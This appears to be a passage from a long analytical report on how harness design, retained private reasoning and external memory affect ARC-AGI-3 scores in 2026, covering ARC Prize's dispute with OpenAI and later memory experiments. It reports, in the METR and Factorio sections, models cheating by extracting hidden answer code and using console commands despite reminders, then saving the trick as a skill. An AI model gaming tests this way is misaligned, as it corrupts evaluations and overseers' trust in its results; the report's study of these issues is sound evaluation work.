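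ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness's success on seen games does not transfer to unseen ones. The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% on TR87 as a result on a known game and the 0% on BP35 as a result on an unfamiliar one. But TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so both games were apparently new to them. If so, the harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another. Nearly all human testers also failed to finish BP35, so a score of 0% there is weak evidence against any harness.

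A later result also counts against ARC Prize's conclusion. In ARC Prize's annual competition, entrants build systems for the benchmark and are tested on the fully private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, so purpose-built software can do well on games its developers have never seen. ARC Prize's other reason for excluding such software still holds, because a system prepared for these games may be no better at anything else.

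The Duke test has little bearing on retained reasoning in particular, because the harness gave Opus 4.6 both a programming tool and better access to its past, and ARC Prize did not test the two separately.

### OpenAI's case for product settings

OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model in isolation, since the score also depends on API settings, the harness and the prompt. Even a minimal harness involves such choices, including deleting reasoning. OpenAI recommended comparing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. A score obtained without Sol's earlier reasoning is of limited use to someone deciding whether to use Sol in those products, but it is more relevant to developers whose software still runs on Chat Completions.

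OpenAI has an obvious interest in the settings it recommends, because they tripled its score. But the tests by Li and colleagues are independent evidence that a shared harness can be unfair, since deleting every model's reasoning handicaps some models far more than others.

ARC Prize's comparison with human players is another reason to keep the reasoning. Its testing policy aims to give all test-takers, human or machine, the same procedure. According to ARC Prize, the people in its study had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they made their last move. Under the official harness, a model could write notes but lost its private reasoning. ARC Prize defends this by saying that the harness provides all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to write down. That makes note-taking part of the test for models, although it wasn't for people.

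In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 objected to the ban on harnesses altogether, calling them the obvious next step for problems of this kind. The post also claims that ARC Prize had already shown a human-made harness saturating the benchmark, but the only harness with a perfect public score in the technical report replays human moves.

### Chollet's reply

Chollet answered OpenAI in late July, and The Decoder added his reply to its article. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He wrote that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. He also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had often discussed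 how to test OpenAI's models, especially regarding compaction.

In the words The Decoder quotes, Chollet accepted the new settings but did not call the 7.8% score wrong. The Decoder still read his reply as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. ARC Prize also defended its standardised approach as keeping comparisons fair. Noqta reports that ARC Prize wanted the main leaderboard to show models with their reasoning settings, tested by one method across providers, and to leave out full coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. A single method is hard to combine with settings that differ by provider, and Chollet's reply did not explain how ARC Prize would do it.

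His position is still consistent with the original rules. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said it would test models through general-purpose APIs and predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind those APIs. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which users got models to write out their reasoning step by step, and which OpenAI later built into o1. Memory management has followed a similar path. Developers once had to write their own software to summarise a long history, but now they can turn on compaction.

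Chollet's criteria would also allow features that ARC Prize normally excludes. A general-purpose code tool offered to every API user would meet the criteria, but ARC Prize turns off code execution by default and promises to declare any exception. It also turns off web search, because that could leak the withheld games. One commenter in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, an online discussion, asked whether the chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini count as harnesses, since they make tool calls. Whether a feature belongs to the model or to the harness depends partly on which company runs it and where.

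### Did Claude keep its reasoning?

The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features the Claude API already offered. This would have been more serious than a poor choice of settings. If the official harness kept Claude's reasoning and dropped Sol's, then Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8% were measured under different conditions.

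The published evidence does not settle the question. OpenAI's post covers only what happened to Sol's reasoning. ARC Prize's documentation describes one program for all providers, with a separate configuration for each model, but does not specify which parts of each provider's response the program sends back.

Two other sources suggest the treatment was equal. *When the harness decides success* describes the Standard harness as leaving out reasoning, with no exception for Claude. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's servers remove reasoning from older turns. If that rule applied to Opus 5 and each frame arrived as a new user message, Claude would have lost its earlier reasoning even if the harness had sent it back. But Anthropic may have different rules for newer models. The harness is open source, and the code and configurations ARC Prize used in July would show what it sent to each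 provider.

Deleting both models' earlier reasoning could still have hurt Sol more, because its visible notes were brief. Opus 5 would have lost less if its notes were fuller.

### Two harnesses with separate labels

In September, ARC Prize began using separate scores to answer the two sides' questions when it published its results for GPT-6 Astra. It kept the official harness, now called the Standard harness, and added a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features a provider has built for its own models.

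| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do models compare through the same minimal interface? | How well does a model perform with its provider's memory features? |
| Memory between turns | Recent frames, moves and visible notes | For Astra, private reasoning as well |
| Long histories | Oldest turns deleted | For Astra, compaction |
| Same for every provider | Yes | No |

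ARC Prize says it will report results from both harnesses from now on and label each one. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score when it is quoted outside the leaderboard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness, a mistake TNW had also made in its own launch coverage. The matching comparison is between Astra's best Standard score, 62.7%, and Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize ran both tests and documents both harnesses in its testing repository, although TNW calls the Provider Adapter OpenAI's own harness. By December the caveat was reaching at least some readers, as Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% but needed a provider adapter to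 do so.

Chollet's other condition was clear reporting of costs. ARC Prize calculates them from retail prices, and its policy limits a single run on the semi-private games to $10,000. Each of the twelve Astra runs in the September results cost more than $17,000, so ARC Prize evidently does not always enforce the limit. Because an enforced limit can end games early, a fair comparison requires each run's actual spending limit as well as its final cost.

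### Reasoning that testers cannot read

The Provider Adapter preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize acknowledges it does not see, and better labels cannot fix this drawback. ARC Prize cannot read OpenAI's private reasoning under the Standard harness either, but that reasoning disappears after each move, and the transcript contains everything the model carries forward. With the adapter, a move can depend on something the model wrote fifty turns earlier that no outsider can read.

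This makes it harder to learn why a model succeeds or fails. In May, ARC Prize had described access to the reasoning behind a score as an advantage of ARC-AGI-3, and its study of 160 replays depended on that access. A similar study of the adapter runs would have to rely on the moves and the text of the model's replies. Published replays can omit some readable text too. ARC Prize says the harness shortens long outputs and reasoning to keep the data sent with each action under 16 kilobytes, while the full responses remain in the tester's local recordings.

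Readable reasoning has previously exposed a problem that a model's answers alone would not have revealed. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC's puzzles. ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the model had probably seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

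Hidden reasoning also makes Chollet's rule hard to enforce. Anyone can check whether a setting is available to all users by trying to turn it on, but an outsider cannot check whether a provider tuned its compaction on puzzle games. ARC Prize already had to trust providers in similar ways, because a company could train a model on imitations of the games or run hidden tools behind its API. The withheld games protect against memorised solutions but not against practice on games of the same type. An academic panel reviews ARC Prize's testing policy, but not individual results.

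OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving testers access to the raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. It had already done this for another organisation that tested Sol.

### What outside tests can miss

When a test discards a model's reasoning between turns, a pass still shows that the model has the ability being tested, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it needed the discarded reasoning. Underestimating a model in this way makes a puzzle benchmark's ranking misleading. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same error could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards, while ordinary users get more out of it than the testers did.

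OpenAI had already traced low scores on another benchmark to dropped reasoning before the ARC-AGI-3 case, and its own staff were surprised both times. Outside testers know less about how OpenAI trains and runs its models, so they could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

By then OpenAI was already giving some testers instructions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, a month before OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 post. OpenAI had given METR a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors" and access to Sol's raw reasoning. METR does not report how it used the guide or whether its own harness kept reasoning between steps, so the guide's effect on the results is unknown.

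METR's evaluation also shows that an error in testing can make a model look more capable than it is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It also believes a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could alter a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

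METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these and the long-term trend in AI progress, it judged that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement therefore depends partly on how OpenAI obtained its scores. A generic harness may understate what a model can do, but using the developer's guide and scores makes independent testers more dependent on the company they are checking. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

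ARC Prize now runs both kinds of harness, which lets testers measure how much a result depends on the setup. For decisions about safeguards, the higher score matters more, provided it was not obtained by cheating, because anyone with API access can turn on the same settings.

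## August to November 2026: later tests of what memory contributes

OpenAI's July test changed two settings at once, so it could not show whether Sol needed its private reasoning back or only a better record of the game. Meanwhile, other developers were giving models memory outside their context, in logs, notes or running programs, on the same 25 public games. If a model plays well with such a memory after losing its earlier private reasoning, it needs the information more than the reasoning. In September, ARC Prize ran its own test on the withheld games, without the code tools that complicate the other results.

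### A searchable log

The most informative test of external memory came from *PRO-LONG*, a Duke University paper by Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026). It gave coding agents a text file of every move and board so far as they played. The file can reach 320,000 lines, too many to read through, so the agents search it with commands or short Python programs, for example to find every move that raised the score.

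The comparison agent was the same except that it had no log. It could run code, save notes to files and see up to about 250,000 tokens of recent history. Each game ended after 500 actions. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% over five runs without the log and 41.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% with the log. Across three models, the average gain from the log was 18.0 points. When Fox and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000 actions, Claude Fable 5 scored 94.6% at a cost of about $1,500.

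Retained private reasoning probably contributed little to GPT-5.5's gain. Each round of play began with a new user message, which by default caused OpenAI's API to remove that model's earlier reasoning. But the harness logs the short plan the agent writes in each round as well as the moves and boards, so the agent can look up its earlier conclusions and the evidence for them. Fox and colleagues did not test a log without the plans, so it is unclear how much the plans helped and how much the record of moves and boards did.

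They did test the loss of other kinds of memory. Deleting all the agent's own notes and programs after every call lowered GPT-5.5's score from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but only from 41.2% to 40.7% with it. They also made Codex, the harness GPT-5.5 ran in, compact the context more often, lowering the threshold in steps from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. The agent without a log got steadily worse, while the agent with one scored 44.3%, slightly more than before. The results at lower thresholds come from single runs, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed the same pattern in a different harness. Compaction therefore seems to lose information that a player needs, and a full record outside the context can make up for the loss.

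The log helped most in games where the current board does not show how the game works. In M0R0, a maze where the player controls two blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In CD82, the paint-dipping game from OpenAI's video, GPT-5.5 did well either way, but its successful runs took a median of 213 actions with the log and 271 without.

The benefit also grew with the length of the history. Fox and colleagues had agents play NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt, five times in a row from the same starting seed. On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 scored only modestly higher with the log than without it. After five attempts, its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. This fits the view that performance drops mainly because the model loses information, since it has little information to lose early in a game.

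### Skills, notes and live Python sessions

With a log, the model still has to interpret the evidence each time. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system that also stores interpretations. Its memory consists of written facts, reusable programs called skills, instructions for helper agents and a strategy that the model can edit. After each completed level or lost game, and at regular intervals, a separate model call rereads the raw record and corrects these entries. Each fact has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule the agent has repeatedly confirmed. The rating makes the agent less likely to mistake a guess for a rule later.

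With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. The same model scored 8.25% for $5,674 in Hermes, another harness that can run code and save skills. Because both systems could run code, this comparison is better evidence about persistence than most. In Hermes, 86% of the 18,717 tool calls ran code and only about 13 saved a skill or a memory, so the model kept rewriting similar solvers. In Continual Harness, 62% of the moves came from saved skills.

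Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but it took an average of 15.3 times the human baseline on them, while Continual Harness took 1.48 times. The stopping rules exaggerate this contrast. Continual Harness quit a game when it exceeded five times the baseline on a level, whereas Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions and finish levels very slowly. Those slow levels added almost nothing to Hermes's score, so the rules do not explain why Continual Harness scored more than twice as much. The additional calls that reread the record might explain part of the difference in scores, and so might chance, since Karten reports one run per game.

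Prime Agent, an open-source coding agent from Prime Intellect, includes Continual Harness and adds a Python session that stays open during the game. The model can keep a board or a list of rules in a variable after the text has left its context, and it can search the full history on disk. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. Prime Intellect's announcement, also titled *Prime Agent*, identifies the model as Claude Opus 5 and lists three runs, which scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%.

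Opus 5's 30% is ARC Prize's score for the semi-private games at high effort, while Prime Agent played the public games. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. They also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, which has its own code tools, and it scored below the official results. That could be good evidence for Prime Agent's memory, but they cite the official scores instead of their own. Opus 5 has also completed every public level in Claude Code with the VISTA harness, so something else in their setup may have lowered its score.

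Prime Intellect says nobody has yet trained a model to use Prime Agent. Opus 5's results therefore suggest that a model can play well using a form of memory it did not encounter in training, although Anthropic presumably trained it on other coding agents.

Persistent memory can preserve bad behaviour too. In Factorio, a factory-building game, a model using Prime Agent discovered that console commands could put resources directly into its machines. It used the trick despite repeated reminders not to cheat and then saved it as a reusable skill.

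NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with Opus 5, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, 12% fewer than VISTA used with the same model. NVIDIA's system, AVO, came out of work on faster code for graphics chips. It keeps test results and accumulated reasoning in a persistent memory, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA suggests that the memory may have reduced repeated exploration, but acknowledges that the experiment did not measure the memory's contribution separately.

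*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes the clearest case of a model playing without its earlier private reasoning. The run combined Opus 5 with PRO-LONG's method. The published code creates a new agent each time the game needs more moves, so only the files remain between calls. The model still completed every level. It wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, and these and the log contained much of what it had worked out.

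Tufa Labs' The Duck deletes old messages in much the same way as ARC Prize's official harness. Faisal says it keeps only the instructions and recent history, so it can play indefinitely without filling the context. But the model works in a live Python session, where the values and functions it defines can remain available after the messages that defined them are deleted. The Duck runs on a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Faisal's announcement gives no score. The team later won the whole track with 72.56%, but may have used a revised system. Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and to showing the model pictures as well as text, and reports that hand-made tools made play worse.

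Unlike encrypted reasoning, written knowledge can also pass from one company's model to another's. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a project in which agents learn from manuals that GPT-5.6 wrote about the games. With those manuals, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78% and 96.42% in two runs. The project's scoreboard, Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, includes no Gemini run without manuals, so the size of the benefit is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% when it started without manuals and between 94.81% and 100% in three runs with them. A player with a manual no longer has to discover the game's rules, so only the 96.15% score measures what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

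The table compares the systems with full scores on the public set.

| System | Model | What remains between calls | Score | Same model with less memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | Full log, plans and files | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Continual Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Facts, skills and strategy | 20.54% | 8.25% (Hermes) |
| Prime Agent | Claude Opus 5 | Python session, history and skills | 95.2% (median of three) | Not published |
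| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | Test results and accumulated reasoning | 100% | Not published |
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | Full log and files | 99.95% | Not published |

The developers reported all of these scores themselves. ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it cannot confirm such scores and checks them only in exceptional cases. Prime Intellect and Bedi both compare their results with a human baseline of 95.4%, which Prime Intellect describes as ARC Prize's figure for experts. That baseline is about twice OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, so a system that exceeds it has done much better than an ordinary first-time player.

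### What code adds besides memory

All of these systems let the model run programs, which the official harness doesn't allow. Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving GPT-5.5 the full log and adding tools one step at a time.

| Tools | Score with the full log |
|---|---|
| Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Text search added | 27.2% |
| Python added | 38.3% |
| Writing and editing files added | 41.2% |

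GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% with the log but no way to search it or run code, and 24.0% with every tool but no log. Each score is a little over half of what it reached with both. There is no comparable score for an agent with neither. If that agent scored 5.9%, the effects of the log and the tools would add up, and if it scored more, they would reinforce each other. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test, but that test used other games and an older prompt, so its result can't be used for this comparison.

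Code helps a player in ways unrelated to memory. A program reads a grid of 4,096 numbers without error and can try thousands of possible moves before the player makes one. In M0R0, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. Sol was weakest at long plans, so it might have gained from a code tool even with the same memory.

Code is also a form of memory, because a working solver contains the rules of the game. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, the model wrote a small library of programs for TU93, a maze with guards. It started with a program for navigation, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

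A strong model can evidently do without its earlier private reasoning if it can store what it needs elsewhere and find it again. Private reasoning may still be useful to a model without such a store, as Sol was under the official harness. None of these developers switched private reasoning on and off while keeping the external memory the same, and in PRO-LONG and AVO that memory included some of the model's written reasoning.

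### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize published its test of GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, the day OpenAI released the model. The test compared the Standard harness with the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize leaves code tools off by default, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the coding agents. The table gives the scores on the 55 semi-private games and the cost of each run.

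| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

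The Provider Adapter scored higher at all six settings, by margins far too large to be due to chance. ARC Prize ran both sides of the comparison itself, on games the developer had not seen, so the main doubts about OpenAI's experiment with Sol don't apply here. But ARC Prize still changed retained reasoning and compaction together.

The six adapter runs cost about $118,000 in total, roughly half as much as the six Standard runs. The adapter runs also got cheaper as reasoning effort rose, probably because more thought before each move shortened the games and so reduced the number of requests.

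ARC Prize also reports that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster. These figures cover 167 pairs of a game and an effort setting in which Astra solved the game under both harnesses, drawn from both the public and semi-private sets. Six settings and 80 games would make 480 pairs, so the figures cover about a third of the possible pairs, probably the easier ones. They leave out the games that Astra solved only with the adapter. The 49% also can't be compared with the sixfold reduction that OpenAI reported for Sol, because OpenAI counted only output tokens.

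Under the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is so close to the top of the scale that scores can hardly differ between effort settings. One game is worth 1.8 points. Because level scores can reach 115%, high scores on some levels can also offset slow play on others. In a six-level game, a model can take as long as it is allowed on level 2 and still score 100% if it earns 115% on the other five levels. The gain looks largest at low effort mainly because the Standard score is lowest there.

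Astra lost points under the Standard harness even though its visible notes were unusually good. In the game S5I5, it recorded the lengths of the coloured mechanisms, the coordinates of their control buttons and a plan that included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In WA30, it recorded the turn number and the player's position, direction and what the player was carrying. If the losses came mainly from having to repeat lost work, notes like these should have recovered most of them, but a gap of 35.9 points remained at maximum effort.

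One explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra on histories that contained its earlier reasoning, so it plays worse without it. Another is that the notes disappeared. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as carrying a model's chosen notes "throughout the environment". But if the harness deletes the oldest turns when the context fills, a note lasts for the whole environment only if the model keeps copying it into new replies.

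### The gain at effort none

With reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model at that setting should write little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Constantin (2026) pointed out in a TNW article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, that 96.7% was 34 points higher than the score of the Standard run at maximum effort.

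If Astra had almost no private reasoning to lose, losing it cannot explain a difference of 61.5 points. The training explanation also fits poorly, because a model that writes no private reasoning leaves no gaps in its history. The most likely cause is how each harness handles a long game. If the Standard harness had the same limit as in July, Astra had access to no more than about 40 turns. Under the adapter, compaction kept a summary of older turns. The adapter may also have given Astra access to more of its recent play, but ARC Prize does not report how long a history could grow before compaction began.

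Some hidden reasoning may have taken place even at this setting. A model has to judge which observations matter when it summarises a game, so compaction may itself involve reasoning. The hidden state could also contain work that OpenAI does not count as reasoning effort. Outsiders cannot check either possibility because they cannot read the state.

If compaction produced most of the gain with reasoning effort set to none, it may also have produced much of the gain at the other settings. Under the adapter, raising the effort from none to high added only 3.2 points, which includes the benefits of both thinking before each move and keeping those thoughts. However, the score could have risen by at most 3.3 points, so retained reasoning could matter more on harder games.

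Sol may also have depended more than Astra on private reasoning that the official harness deleted, because Sol is a weaker model and wrote brief notes under that harness. ARC Prize could test the role of compaction by running either model at high effort with compaction on and earlier reasoning removed.

### Why no reasoning beat low effort

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% at low effort. One would normally expect more reasoning to help, or at least do no harm. The 17.7-point difference equals the score from almost ten perfect games out of 55.

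ARC Prize ran each setting once, so chance could account for part of this difference. If the standard deviation for a single game is roughly 28 points, as estimated earlier, the difference between two runs of 55 games would have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. The observed difference is more than three times that. The 3.4-point gap between the none and medium effort settings is smaller than that standard deviation and could easily be chance.

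A possible reason, though only a conjecture, is that Astra reasoned in its visible replies at effort none, where it had no other place to work through a problem before naming its move. The Standard harness keeps those replies, so the reasoning remains available on later turns. At low effort, the model can reason privately and return a short reply, and the harness then deletes the private reasoning. Astra would be reasoning more on each turn but carrying less forward. At high effort and above, it may reason enough on each turn to work out again much of what it lost.

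The adapter scores give this idea some support. If low effort simply led to worse decisions than no reasoning, Astra should also have done worse at low effort when the harness kept everything. Instead, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 96.7% with no reasoning, although scores this close to the maximum are weak evidence about which setting is better.

The Standard run cost $49,791 at none and $38,166 at low. Longer visible replies could explain the higher cost at none, but so could longer games, which a model plays when it gets past more levels before it fails.

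ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs on individual games, so outsiders could check the conjecture. If it is right, Astra's visible replies should be longer with effort set to none than with effort set to low. In games that Astra won only at none, its later moves should rely on rules it stated in earlier replies. At low, it should more often test the same idea twice. A more direct test would be a new run at low effort, with Astra instructed to write out its reasons in every reply. If the conjecture is right, the score should rise well above 17.5%.

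### Scores from August to November

ARC Prize's results page lists 16 new ARC-AGI-3 scores between August and late November.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Grok 4.6 | 2.11% |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.26% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
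| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | 0.42% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.81% |
| 19 October | Mercury 3 Preview | 0.17% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

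The page does not label its results by harness. GPT-6's 99.95% matches Astra's Provider Adapter run at high effort, so the page evidently shows a model's best result from either harness. Faisal reported that GPT-6.2's 100% also came from the adapter. ARC Prize does not name the harness for Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.09% or Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%.

The missing labels make it hard to judge how much the models themselves improved. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% under the official harness in July. If Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% under the Standard harness, Anthropic's models improved a great deal in under four months. If it used the Provider Adapter, better memory could account for a large part of the rise, as it did for Astra. The gap between the six models above 96% and the eight below 11% is also hard to interpret, because ARC Prize may not have run all of them under the same conditions.

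ARC Prize does not appear to have retested GPT-5.6 Sol with the Provider Adapter. The page still listed the model's score as 7.78% in late November, and a higher adapter score would presumably have replaced it, since the page shows the adapter result for GPT-6.
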